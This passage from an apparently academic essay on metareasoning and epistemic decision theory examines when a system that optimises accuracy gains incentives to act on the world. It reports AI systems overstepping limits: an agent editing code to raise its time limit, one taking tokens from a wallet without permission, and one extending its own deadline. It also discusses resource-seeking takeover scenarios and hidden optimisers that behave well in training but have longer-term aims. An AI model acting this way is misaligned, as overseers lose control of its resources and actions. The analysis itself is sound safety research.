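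They compare the bribe to a strategy for choosing a birthday present. A man could buy his partner socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks. The present would match her desires perfectly, but only because he changed her desires to fit it. They argue that good epistemic rules make beliefs accurate by fitting them to the world, even when changing the world to fit the beliefs would make them more accurate.

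This seems right to me as an account of rational belief only if we also accept a consequence that Konek and Levinstein state openly. If Emily wants only accuracy, taking the bribe is the best way for her to get it.

### Other replies to the bribe

Joyce and Weatherson (2019), in *Accuracy and the Imps*, argue that taking this particular bribe wouldn't make Emily's beliefs more accurate overall. Greaves scores eleven beliefs, but anyone who holds them is committed to many others. One of these concerns the claim that there is a child in front of Emily if and only if the first summerhouse child comes out. If Emily takes the bribe, she will be certain that this claim is false when it is certain to be true.

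They therefore score her beliefs about all 2,048 combinations of the eleven children being outside or not. If Emily believes what she sees, she spreads her belief evenly over 1,024 combinations, and her squared errors add up to 1,023/1,024, or just under 1. If she takes the bribe, she gives a probability of 1 to a false combination and 0 to the true one, so her squared errors add up to 2, making her about twice as inaccurate. Joyce and Weatherson prove that the bribe also lowers her accuracy under a wide range of other scoring rules.

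Joyce and Weatherson admit that other bribes still improve accuracy. Suppose Emily is unsure whether there is a child in front of her and only has to lower her probability from 1/2 to 1/4 to make all ten children come out. If there is a child there half the time, her average error over the 2,048 combinations falls from about 1 to 0.63. Scoring every combination is also unusual in practice. Joyce and Weatherson note that meteorologists often score rain forecasts one day at a time, without scoring combinations of days.

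Sylvan's *Critical Notice of Epistemic Consequentialism* reports that Joyce also proposes a limit on epistemic decision theory: it applies only if agents are committed to using the degrees of belief they choose, for example to estimate truth values or to set prices for bets. Emily would hardly bet her savings that the lawn in front of her is empty, so on this view she hasn't really adopted the belief that the bribe requires.

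Other philosophers accept the trade-off. According to Sylvan, Julia Driver suggests that the fundamental epistemic norms permit such trade-offs, but that people shouldn't use those norms to decide what to believe. Richard Pettigrew defends the trade-offs at greater length and explains the intuition against them as an error.

Selim Berker rejects the framework that produces the problem. In *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, he argues that theories which derive what people should believe from epistemic value lead to implausible trade-offs, much as some theories in ethics do. Clayton Littlejohn agrees that the good of a belief isn't something to promote, but he still thinks beliefs serve an aim. Sylvan doubts this is coherent, because an aim is by definition something to bring about.

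### Choosing a computation is an act

A metalevel policy chooses acts, and it values each computation by its consequences. If the terminal reward is accuracy, this is the practical evaluation that Konek and Levinstein describe, applied to a primality test instead of a particle collider. Their defence of rational belief therefore doesn't protect a metalevel policy from bribes.

The standard for states still applies to part of the process. Emily chooses her degree of belief directly, whereas a metalevel policy selects only which computation to run. The result and Bayesian updating then determine the belief, and a proper scoring rule makes it best to report that belief honestly. Such a system can't take Greaves's bribe in its original form, because believing something against the evidence isn't one of its available actions.

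An agent can still be bribed through the choice of what to examine. Suppose Emily hasn't yet looked at the lawn and thinks there is a 50% chance that a child is there. She knows that if she looks, each of the ten summerhouse children will toss a coin to decide whether to come out, and that if she doesn't, all ten will come out. Her expected squared error is 0 for the lawn and 2.5 for the summerhouse if she looks, and 0.25 for the lawn and 0 for the summerhouse if she doesn't. To maximise her accuracy, she should not look at the lawn, because her choice controls what the other children do.

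None of the arguments against taking the original bribe applies here. Her beliefs match her evidence whichever option she takes, so she passes Konek and Levinstein's test. She would willingly bet on those beliefs, as Joyce requires. Scoring all 2,048 combinations still favors not looking, since her error is about 1 if she looks and 0.5 if she doesn't. Berker's objection concerns what people should believe, and she believes nothing she shouldn't. Even Sylvan, who rejects consequentialism about belief, allows that it may suit some mental actions, such as betting that something is true.

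The bribe works only because the children respond to what Emily examines. L. J. Savage's decision theory excludes such cases by requiring that the probabilities of states of the world do not depend on the agent's choice. Konek and Levinstein illustrate what goes wrong without this condition. A cook who treats "eat heartily" and "go hungry" as fixed possibilities will conclude that leaving the oven off is better, since it saves gas in both cases.

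Early work in epistemic decision theory took this independence for granted, and many computations satisfy it. The attack on the chessboard is sound or unsound regardless of which line the program examines, so a program rewarded for accuracy can gain only by changing its beliefs.

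## The argument that the optimal policy affects only its own beliefs

The reasoning about the chess program extends to any closed process, meaning one whose computations affect nothing except the beliefs and the bill for computing. For such a process with an accuracy reward, the argument has four premises:

1. No computation alters the facts that the score depends on.
2. The policy has no control over the price and supply of computing.
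3. The final report does not alter the fact it predicts.
4. The policy is optimal for this process and for nothing else.

The conclusion is that the facts have the same probability distribution under every policy, so the optimal policy can't have been chosen for its effect on them. This argument is a reconstruction that combines definitions from metareasoning research with a theory of incentives.

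The usual definitions of a metalevel decision process include the first two premises. Tuisov calls the exclusion of steps that change the external world a substantive restriction, because it rules out systems that act while they deliberate. His version lets the cost and availability of computations depend on which ones the system has already run. For example, expanding one branch of a search tree can make further branches available. This is compatible with the second premise as long as the rule that determines cost and availability is fixed.

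The third premise comes from the theory of scoring rules. Proper scoring rules reward honesty on the assumption that forecasts don't influence outcomes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when forecasts can influence outcomes, the report with the highest expected score is generally not honest.

The fourth premise excludes ulterior purposes. For example, a system might deliberately forecast badly this month so that its owners buy it a faster computer for next month's forecasts. It would get less reward in this month's process, so its policy isn't optimal for that process.

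### The proof

Let Θ stand for all the facts that bear on the reward, including the rule that sets prices, and let p(θ) be the probability that Θ has the value θ before any computing starts. A policy μ gives the probability of each next computation c after the history h so far. Running c returns a result y, with a probability that depends on the facts. The probability of a complete run is then

P(θ, c₁, y₁, c₂, y₂, …) = p(θ) × [μ(c₁) p(y₁ | c₁, θ)] × [μ(c₂ | h₁) p(y₂ | c₂, θ, h₁)] × …

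where h₁ is the history after the first result, and stopping counts as a final choice that returns no result.

To find the probability of θ under this policy, we add up the probabilities of all the runs that contain it, starting with the last bracket. The probabilities of a computation's possible results add up to 1, and so do those of the policy's possible choices, so the last bracket drops out. Each earlier bracket then drops out in the same way, leaving only p(θ), which doesn't contain μ. The first three premises allow us to write the same θ throughout. If a computation or the report could change the facts, we would need a new θ after each step.

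Suppose we add a reward g(θ) that depends only on the facts θ. Its expected value, Σ p(θ) g(θ), is the same for every policy, so adding it doesn't change how the policies rank. In the primality example, a system that would also receive a large bonus if the 100-digit number N were prime should run the same tests as one that would receive the bonus if N were composite.

Policies differ in how well their reports fit the facts. Running ten tests makes it likely that the system will report a high probability if N is prime and zero if it isn't. An optimal policy improves this fit without using too much computation, and it can do so only by changing the system's beliefs.

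The proof doesn't require the system's own probabilities to be correct, because p(θ) can instead be the actual frequency of the facts. It therefore also applies to the chess program with a wrong model of its simulations.

The conclusion follows almost by definition from the premises. It still shows that planning several steps ahead to maximise a reward is not enough to give a system aims in the world. In *Partial Agency* (2019), Abram Demski asks how anything can optimise for truth "only in one direction", changing beliefs to match reality but never reality to match beliefs, when a loss function measures only the mismatch. In a closed process, this happens because the system has no action that could make reality match its beliefs.

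### The argument as an influence diagram

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as a graph, with nodes for the decision, the reward and the other variables, and arrows from causes to effects. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to work out which variables a system has reason to influence.

They define an instrumental control incentive with a thought experiment. Suppose a system follows an optimal policy, and a variable X takes the value it would have had under some other decision, while the system's actual decision keeps all its other effects. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if this would change the expected reward under every optimal policy.

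Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the reward. Without such a path, either the decision can't affect X or X can't affect the reward, so there is no incentive. For the converse, they show that in any diagram with such a path, some set of numbers produces the incentive, though others may not.

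Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to make the user more emotional and easier to predict. The designers could instead reward it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The posts would still influence the user's opinions, but the opinions would no longer influence the reward.

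In a closed process with an accuracy reward, the decision is the choice of a metalevel policy. Everitt and colleagues consider a single decision node adequate to represent the choice of a whole policy in a Markov decision process. In the diagram, arrows run from this node to the results the system sees and to the total penalty for computing. The results influence the beliefs, the beliefs determine the report, and both the report and the total penalty influence the reward. The facts influence the results, because a primality test turns out differently for primes and composites, and they influence the reward, because the score compares the report with the facts. The penalty rate for computing influences the total penalty. No arrow runs from the policy, the beliefs or the report to the facts or the penalty rate.

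| Variable | Can the policy affect it? | Does the reward depend on it? | Is a control incentive possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results the system sees | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bill for computing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Facts the report is about | No | Yes | No |
| Price of computing | No | Yes | No |
| Heat from the processor | Yes | No | No |

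The rows for the facts and the price depend on Everitt and colleagues' distinction between a control incentive and the value of control. A variable has value of control if the system could do better by setting it, whether or not the system is able to. The facts have this value under an accuracy reward, because a system that could decide the answer to a question would know the answer without having to compute it. The system lacks a control incentive over the facts only because no arrow leads from its decision to them.

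Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, apply the same reasoning to a more active system. Their idealised agent, BoMAI, works in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and gives it rewards. It maximises only the rewards of the current episode, and opening the door ends the episode. Those rewards are therefore fixed before BoMAI can affect the outside world, so its effects there cannot change them. Unlike the system in a closed process, which affects nobody, BoMAI can still have reasons to influence the operator.

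Everitt and colleagues point out that drawing a diagram of this kind requires knowing the causal relationships first, and that the diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is. According to *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), earlier work on these incentives covered only one agent making one decision. The theorem therefore applies to a single predictor that chooses its whole policy at once, but not directly to several predictors that influence one another.

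### Looking at a coin and forcing it

A small example shows the effect of adding the missing arrow. A fair coin lies under a cup, and the system must report a probability that it shows heads. Its score is the log loss in bits, plus penalties of 0.3 bits for looking under the cup and 0.1 bits for turning the coin to heads.

| Action before reporting | Cost | Log loss | Total loss | Chance that the coin shows heads |
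|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Look | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Force heads | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

If the system can only stop or look, the process is closed and the best policy is to look. The coin shows heads half the time under either action. If the system can also force the coin to show heads, the best policy is to do so, although the objective is still log loss plus costs.

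The definition of a control incentive gives the same result. Suppose the system forces heads and reports heads with certainty, but the coin lands as it would have if the system had stopped at once. The report would be wrong half the time, and log loss is infinite when a certain report is wrong. The system therefore has an incentive to control the coin. If it could only look at the coin, the same substitution would change nothing, because looking doesn't affect how the coin lands.

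The system forces the coin whenever doing so gives the lowest total of action penalty and expected report loss, so it has no general preference for heads or for forcing. If it could force tails for a penalty of 0.05, it would do that instead. If its attempt to turn the coin to heads succeeded only 90% of the time and otherwise left the coin alone, the coin would show heads with probability 0.95. The report would then have an expected loss of 0.29 bits, for a total of 0.39 with the penalty included, and the system would look instead.

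The limit on what the policy does to the coin therefore comes from the available actions. The accuracy goal is the same in both processes, and it does not prevent the policy from forcing the coin when an available action can do so.

People who pay for forecasts have the same problem. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, warn that a prediction market on terrorist attacks may give people a reason to carry one out, and that a company's internal market on a product launch may encourage sabotage. They try to solve this by changing the scoring rule rather than limiting the available actions, and characterise all the proper scoring rules that never reward actions against the payer's interests.

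To see how such a rule can work, suppose a forecaster gives a product launch a probability p of success. Under the Brier score, their expected squared error is p(1 − p), so they can gain by making failure certain. Adding a bonus of 1 for a successful launch makes the expected score p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so sabotage would lower it. Honest reporting is still optimal because the bonus doesn't depend on the report. But the forecaster now has a reason to help the launch succeed, which is a goal about the world. Shi and colleagues also prove that in the worst case the cost of such rules, relative to ordinary mechanisms, grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

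### When the last step acts on the world

The argument fails when the reward depends on the quality of the decision, even if every computation is harmless. In the tornado example of Callaway and colleagues, the manager's simulations don't affect the storm, but they inform the decision to evacuate people.

Suppose a city has a 10% chance of serious damage, and the penalties are again 1 for evacuating it and 20 for wrongly leaving people there. Without a simulation, leaving people in place has an expected penalty of 2, so the manager evacuates and incurs a penalty of 1. A simulation that settled the question would let the manager evacuate only when necessary, which reduces the expected penalty to 0.1. The simulation doesn't change the 10% chance of damage, but it is worth running because it lowers the chance that people have to leave their homes from 100% to 10%.

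In the diagram, a path now runs from the metalevel policy through the beliefs and the evacuation to the residents, and then to the reward. An added reward for how the residents fare would no longer be the same for every policy, so it could change which policy is best.

The diagram also separates the forecaster from the gambler, even though their optimal policies were identical. For the gambler, a path runs from the policy through the bet and the resulting wealth to the reward. The forecaster's diagram does not include wealth. Both run the same simulations, but only the gambler runs them to affect something outside their own beliefs.

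### Harm without an incentive

A system can damage something it has no incentive to affect. In the table of variables, heat from the processor has no control incentive, but the policy still produces heat. Everitt and colleagues state that their definition ignores side effects, including those that every optimal policy produces.

Such side effects can matter a great deal. Suppose designers change the ventilator system so that it only has to report whether the patient was in respiratory failure when she arrived. They score its accuracy and penalize it for using electricity, but not for delay. The four premises hold, because no computation can change her condition on arrival. The optimal policy may still spend half an hour computing while she deteriorates. It doesn't aim at her deterioration, but its reward gives it no reason to prevent it.

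Horvitz and colleagues included the harm from delay in the reward so that the system would stop computing in time. This also gives the system an incentive to influence the patient's condition. If designers leave an outcome out of the reward, they remove the incentive to protect it as well as the incentive to manipulate it.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, study when it is safe to leave an outcome out of a system's objective. They train a system to maximise only the part of its effect on the reward that doesn't pass through a sensitive variable, such as a user's political beliefs. The system then has no incentive to control that variable, but may still change it systematically as a side effect. The method therefore works only if the variable is "stable", meaning that unmotivated actions are unlikely to cause harm. They compare this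 to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily under the right pressure but survives random fumbling. They call proving stability an open challenge. A patient who can't breathe is not stable in this sense, since waiting is enough to harm her.

LawZero's safety argument relies on a similar restriction. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) considers harms that would require many coordinated errors, which a predictor is unlikely to make by chance. It excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. The absence of an incentive to cause harm is good evidence against coordinated harms, but much weaker evidence against harms that need no planning.

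### Opening a closed process

A designer might develop a policy in a closed process and then use it where more actions are possible. The policy's behaviour there depends partly on how the system stores it. A fixed table like the one for the simulation example lists only "simulate" and "stop", so a system that follows it will never force a coin. A planner that solves the Bellman equation again each time will force the coin as soon as its model includes that action and its low cost. A learned policy's behaviour depends on how it generalises, which may be hard to predict from its performance in the closed process.

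The proof shows that an added reward for the facts changes no policy's rank in a closed process, so good behaviour there can't show that a system has no preference about the facts. Suppose one system cares only about accuracy and costs, while another also counts tails as a loss of 0.3 bits. When they can only stop or look, the first has an expected total loss of 1 bit if it stops and 0.3 if it looks. The second has 1.15 and 0.45, so both look. If they can also force heads at a cost of 0.4 bits, the first still looks, because 0.3 is less than 0.4, but the second forces heads, because 0.4 is less than 0.45.

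The fourth premise excludes the second system only by assumption. Training selects for behaviour, and *Partial Agency* argues that indifference in the selection process doesn't carry over to the agents it produces. The essay does give a reason to think that ordinary training on separate questions discourages manipulation. If a neural network could slightly worsen one answer to make a later question easier, training would penalise the worse answer and then reward whatever part of the network exploited the easier question, whether or not that part had done the manipulating. But *Partial Agency* allows that a network could contain an optimiser of its own that gives the expected answers during training but has longer-term aims.

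Readers of the essay disagreed about how likely this is. One suggested that a network might develop the goal of having a low value in the memory location that stores its loss. It would answer a wide range of questions well until it could overwrite that location. Another replied that such a goal would require a detailed model of the computer, and that training would more likely produce goals simpler to specify.

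Bengio and colleagues accept that a hidden optimiser could arise but argue that a dangerous one would be rare. Among predictors with the same training loss, they expect only a tiny fraction to make the coordinated errors that serious harm would require. They also argue that training which never rewards the consequences of predictions would not directly favour that fraction. These claims about how common such predictors are and how training selects among them need evidence that the four-premise argument doesn't provide.

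A system with the right goal can still have false beliefs about its situation. Cohen and colleagues warn that a reassuring influence diagram doesn't guarantee reassuring behaviour, because the agent may not believe the diagram. BoMAI might suspect that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds. It might then trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that would later change that number. If nobody has tampered with the memory before, BoMAI can't use its past observations to distinguish this theory from the correct one.

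To fix this, Cohen and colleagues make BoMAI favour models of the world that need little memory to simulate what happens during an episode. A model in which outside events can affect the current rewards has to keep track of those events while the door is shut, which should take more memory. Assuming it does, they prove that with a strong enough penalty on memory, BoMAI will probably eventually believe that intervening in the outside world can't affect its rewards. The proof doesn't establish how long this takes, and until then BoMAI could act on the mistaken theory.

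## When computing changes the world

The four-premise argument requires computations that change only the system's beliefs and the penalty it accumulates for computing. Callaway and colleagues and Tuisov both build this condition into their definitions, but no physical computer strictly satisfies it. Even the chess program uses up time on its clock, which the worked examples replace with a fixed penalty. That replacement is harmless if the penalty accounts for everything that computing does. If it doesn't, the consequences depend on what it omits, and only some omissions give a system goals about the world.

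### Thinking while the world moves

A drone that plans in midair must either use power to hover or fall. Lin models such cases by adding an action called NOP, for "no operation", to the agent's ordinary movements. The planner runs only when the agent chooses NOP, and each NOP advances both the planner and the world by one step.

A state of this process has two parts: the situation in the world, s, and the internal configuration of the planner, χ. In each state the agent either thinks or carries out f(s, χ), the action that its unfinished plan currently recommends. The probabilities of reaching a new state (s′, χ′) are

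thinking: T(s, NOP, s′) × T_B(χ, χ′)

acting: T(s, f(s, χ), s′), with χ unchanged

where T describes how the world moves and T_B how the planner does. In a closed process, the first factor for thinking would be 1 for the current situation and 0 for every other. Here it can be anything, so the value of thinking includes the value of wherever the agent ends up. Lin defines it as the expected cost of reaching the goal if the agent acts now, minus the expected cost if it thinks first.

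In one of Lin's experiments, an agent crosses a 100-by-100 grid, and the wind moves it whenever it pauses to plan. Over most of the grid, the wind blows away from the goal. Planning for one to three steps at the start and then following the plan was close to optimal. Lin's myopic planner gained little, because the wind sometimes carried the agent to a cell it had never planned from, where it had to plan again and drifted further. When Lin added a wind along the northern edge that helped the agent recover, the planner did much better.

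In a few rows and columns of the grid, the wind blows towards the goal. An optimal policy could choose to "think" there even with nothing left to work out, simply because the wind would carry the agent towards the goal.

Lin's agent already has a goal in the world, which is to reach a place. For a system that only makes predictions, the passing of time matters less. A storm moves whether or not the forecaster is computing, and if the question is where it will be at noon, the answer has the same distribution under every policy. But the wording of the question matters. If the ventilator system had to say what the patient's condition was at the time of its report, it could improve its accuracy by waiting until her condition was obvious, perhaps because she had gone into cardiac arrest. Asking about her condition on arrival removes this reason to wait.

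### Choosing where to think

In *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026) train a controller to decide when and where a robot should stop to plan. The robot crosses a grid with randomly placed obstacles and radiation. It absorbs radiation both while moving and while standing still to plan, and the controller aims to minimize the total. Radiation also makes the robot's movements unreliable, with a failure rate that ranges from zero at the lowest level to three in four at the highest. At each step, the controller either runs the planner for a fixed stretch or has the robot carry out the next action of the current plan. Budd and colleagues trained the controller's network by reinforcement learning on 10,000 random maps and tested it on 1,000 new ones.

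A method's excess cost is the amount by which its cost exceeded that of the best possible route. No method can match that route on average, because finding it requires planning. Lin's myopic method had 2.4 times as much excess cost as the new controller, and a learned controller that could plan only at the start had 2.9 times as much. In one trial, the new controller planned for four steps at the start, waited until the robot reached a spot with little radiation to plan for longer, and then paused only once more on a journey of 80 steps.

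The new controller's advantage came almost entirely from looking ahead. Lin's method accounts for the radiation where the robot is standing, but not for the chance that planning a little further on would expose it to less. The new controller could also adjust the planner's settings, but removing that ability made almost no difference on these maps.

In a second test, one of two finish lines was closer but might be blocked, and the robot could find out only by driving there. The best approach is to make a simple plan for reaching the possible obstacle, and to plan the longer route in detail only if the obstacle is there. Lin's method had 37% more excess cost than the new controller, and the method that planned only at the start had 30% more. The new controller's lower excess cost comes from checking whether the obstacle is there instead of planning for both possibilities in advance.

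Budd and colleagues acknowledge that their controller can pause the robot anywhere along its route but can't send it to a safe place to compute off the route, because the planner chooses the route. They suggest integrating the controller and planner more closely, though this would make the method less general. An integrated system could go somewhere solely because it is a better place to compute. They also mention underwater vehicles that send their planning problems to a remote server by satellite and can therefore plan only at the surface. When such a vehicle surfaces to plan, it is acting on the world to obtain computing.

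### What cheaper computing is worth

The simulation example shows how large this incentive can be. The optimal policy earns 0.533 when the penalty for each simulation is 0.05, and 0.577 when it is 0.01. If the system could also take an action that lowered the penalty from 0.05 to 0.01 before it started, an optimal policy would accept a one-time penalty of up to about 0.043 to do so.

The action returns no result and doesn't affect the risky option's chance of success. The averaging rule therefore holds, and a designer who used it to look for interference would find none. But the second premise of the argument for closed processes fails. In the influence diagram, a path now runs from the policy through the price to the reward, so the system can have an incentive to control the price.

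A hard limit on computing creates the same incentive. If simulations are free but the system may run only one, its choice is worth 0.583. A limit of three would raise this to 0.600, and a limit of five to 0.607. A system that could change its limit from one to three would give up as much as 0.017 of that value to do so.

A myopic policy would give up nothing for a lower price or a higher limit, because it assumes that the system is about to stop computing. The same foresight that greatly reduced the radiation exposure of Budd and colleagues' robot makes a larger supply of computing valuable. Designers who replace a myopic policy with a better one should therefore expect the incentive to appear if any of the system's actions can affect its supply.

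### The machine that wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis

The best-known illustration of this incentive is a thought experiment about the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Someone asks a powerful machine to prove it. The machine concludes that it needs more computing power and turns the whole planet into computers, killing everyone on it. In the Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, it converts all the matter in the solar system. The idea is usually credited to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, though the Alignment Forum says only that it may have come from him.

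The example suits metareasoning unusually well because the machine cannot affect whether the hypothesis is true. All the destruction therefore comes from its incentive to get more computing power.

Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have argued that systems with very different final goals will tend to seek the same intermediate ones, such as money, energy, hardware and freedom from interference, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources. This argument, known as instrumental convergence, also applies to a system whose goal is accurate belief. Such a system may have no use for most of what money can buy, but it can nearly always use more computing.

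The hypothesis now has a proof, and finding it did not require converting a planet into computers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced the proof on November 20, 2026, after working with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had verified it.

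That outcome bears on only part of the thought experiment, which has several premises:

- Extra hardware must raise the machine's expected reward by more than the machine is charged for getting it.
- The machine must have actions that would obtain the hardware, and its model must include them.
- It must plan far enough ahead to count the computations that the new hardware would allow.
- Its reward must leave out the damage, or give it very little weight.

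The proof shows that the first premise was false for this theorem, at least for planet-sized amounts of hardware, but it does not affect the other premises. A machine's decision would also depend on how hard the problem looked beforehand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. A machine that shared their view would have overvalued extra hardware.

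### Bounded tasks and fixed prices

One objection is that a sensible designer would give the machine a limited task and a fixed penalty for computing, so the machine would have no reason to acquire anything.

A fixed penalty for computation removes the incentive, because it restores the second premise of the original argument. But the penalty has to be fixed in fact as well as in the designer's model. If it is stored in a file that the system can edit, the system has an action that changes it. Whether the policy uses that action depends on whether the system's own model includes it.

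A bounded task achieves less, because it caps what computing can be worth at a value above zero. In the simulation example, the choice would be worth 0.625 if the system could learn the risky option's chance of success with no loss of reward. An improvement in the supply of computing can therefore be worth at most 0.092 to a system that currently loses 0.05 of reward per simulation. This incentive is small, but the system weighs it only against losses in its own reward. If taking over somebody else's data centre reduced that reward by 0.01, the system would do it, however much the owner lost.

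The cap also doesn't limit how much the system computes once the system can change the penalty for each computation, because Hay and colleagues' bound on the average number of simulations grows without limit as that penalty approaches zero.

A designer can, however, use the cap to work out how large a deterrent has to be. In this example, a penalty of 0.1 for any change to the supply would be enough, because even free simulations wouldn't gain the system enough to offset it. If the task's reward were unlimited, no finite penalty would be enough for every starting point. The penalty works only if the system can't avoid it, for instance by changing the supply without its overseers noticing.

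Some tasks also have a definite end. Once a checker has accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, more hardware adds nothing to the reward for proving it. The incentive to acquire hardware lasts only until the proof is found, and the machine in the thought experiment acts before then. A forecaster may never reach such a point, since another simulation can usually make its probability slightly more accurate.

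### Tool calls that return information and act

A software agent built on a language model gets much of its information from outside by calling tools to search the web, query databases and run programs. Like a computation, each tool call returns a result that the agent couldn't predict with certainty.

Researchers have started to apply the value of computation to these calls. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) proposes that a call is warranted only if its expected utility is positive, and that an agent with a limited budget should make the calls with the largest expected gains. It finds that models don't yet follow such a principle when they decide for themselves.

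*ToolGate* (2026) measures something close to the myopic value. It records the answer an agent would give immediately before and after each tool call, on five sets of questions. The call turned a wrong answer into a right one 11.8% of the time and did the reverse 9.9% of the time, so the average call raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points if the agent answered immediately afterwards. A filter that screened calls in advance cut them from 2.73 to 1.02 per question. Some calls with no immediate benefit may still have been useful for what they made possible later, as with the second simulation in the worked example.

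*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) gives the metalevel decision to a separate controller, which assigns work to other model calls and to coding agents. In each cycle, the controller reviews what the run has established, lists possible next steps, judges which is worth the budget it would use, given how much remains, and sends out the work. A model makes this judgment qualitatively, without calculating expected value. The controller's own calls use the same budget, so its deliberation has to be useful enough to justify what it uses.

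The system was tested on ProgramBench, where agents reconstruct existing programs, with up to 1,200 model calls per task. Using GPT-5.5, it passed 71.5% of tests on average. A version with the same workers but a controller that chose each step in a single call passed 63.7%, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex passed 58.0%. With small budgets, the extra deliberation could make results worse.

Dahal and colleagues write each worker as a function that takes instructions and earlier results and returns an output. They caution that a coding worker may also modify its environment, and that their notation leaves those changes out. The controller therefore values each step for the output it is expected to produce, even though the step can also change the environment.

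Suppose a program must report whether a certain flight had a free seat at noon. It starts with a probability of 50% and is scored by log loss in bits. Searching a timetable site gives the right answer 90% of the time and adds a penalty of 0.1 bits, for an expected total loss of 0.57 bits. Trying to book the seat gives a certain answer and adds a penalty of 0.2 bits, for a total loss of 0.2 bits. The program therefore tries to book, and if there is a seat, another passenger loses it.

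Unlike forcing the coin to show heads, making the booking doesn't change the answer to the program's question, which is whether a seat was free at noon. The program has no incentive to take the seat, because it would do equally well with a query that gave the same answer without taking it. The lost seat is a side effect of looking for information. If the question were whether the flight will have a free seat tonight, a booking could also affect the answer, and the program could have an incentive to control that answer.

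Designers can limit both problems by sorting tools according to what they do to the world. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) uses four classes. A pure tool computes its result from its inputs alone, and a read tool retrieves information without changing anything. A write tool makes a change that someone can correct later, and a destructive tool makes an irreversible one. A short declaration for each tool lets a program check the agent's behaviour automatically, for example by confirming that the agent read a record before changing it. An agent restricted to pure and read tools comes close to a closed process if the declarations are correct.

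Even reading can affect the world if someone is watching. A fund that asks a dealer for the price of a million shares reveals that it may want to trade, and the dealer may raise the price. Like the children in Emily's summerhouse, the dealer responds to what the fund chooses to examine.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) makes a similar distinction within the agent's state. The epistemic state consists of the agent's context, beliefs and accumulated information, and an operator can always restore an earlier version of it by deleting what came later. The world state consists of the changes the agent has made outside itself, which an operator can reverse only in part. Apart from using resources, a closed process changes only the epistemic state. A mistaken computation there wastes those resources and may mislead the system, but nothing else needs to be repaired.

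*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) applies this distinction to the choice of an agent's next step. Its controller decides whether the agent should ask the user a question, search for information, take a reversible action or commit to an irreversible one. To train it, the researchers ran different choices from the same saved situation and compared the outcomes. The controller learned to predict the utility of each choice, which depends on the probability of completing the task and the probability of making an irreversible change without authorisation. This utility explicitly makes the system's goal one about the world. It includes some effects that a measure of information would miss, so it can favour asking before acting.

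### Systems that changed their own limits

Some AI systems have extended or tried to extend their own resources. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2024 case involving an automated research system called The AI Scientist, which had two hours for each experiment. When one experiment took too long, the system tried to edit its code to raise the limit to four hours instead of making the experiment run faster. Grigera Naón's *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (2026) reports that a research model needed to pay fees for a software test and took the tokens from a wallet it had no permission to use.

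The argument about supply predicts actions like these, but they don't show that either system was following an optimal metalevel policy. Programmers often raise a time limit when a script runs out of time, and a model trained on their code may simply do the same. Nobody has shown that either system weighed the value of further computing against the time and other resources it would use.

Similar behaviour can be accidental. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports that in three of five runs, a research agent extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. After software compressed the record of its conversation, the agent mistook a message it had already answered for a new one. In one run it noticed the error and withdrew the extension.

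Current agents can also be poor at managing the resources they already have. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.6 used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours of its allotted time left. It had spent most of the two days moving between hypotheses, and began to test a promising method at scale only after most of the money was gone. An agent that planned its spending better would have kept enough for that test and been better able to work out what a larger budget was worth.

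## Whether the optimal policy meets definitions of an agent

An agent that mismanages its research budget is still an agent. A metalevel policy that only runs simulations and reports a guess is a harder case, and it counts as an agent under some published definitions but not others.

### Three systems to test

Suppose an old medical treatment cures half of patients, and a new one cures patients with an unknown probability θ, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely at the start. A system can simulate patients, each of whom recovers under the new treatment with probability θ.

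- The forecaster must guess whether a particular patient who had the new treatment last year recovered. It earns 1 for a correct guess and loses 0.02 for each simulation. This is a closed process with an accuracy reward.
- The prescriber chooses a treatment for the next patient. It earns 1 if that patient recovers and loses 0.01 for each simulation. This is a closed process that ends in a worldly action.
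- The opened forecaster has the forecaster's task, but its patient is due to have the new treatment tomorrow. Before it starts simulating, it can cancel the treatment for a penalty of 0.1, and untreated patients never recover.

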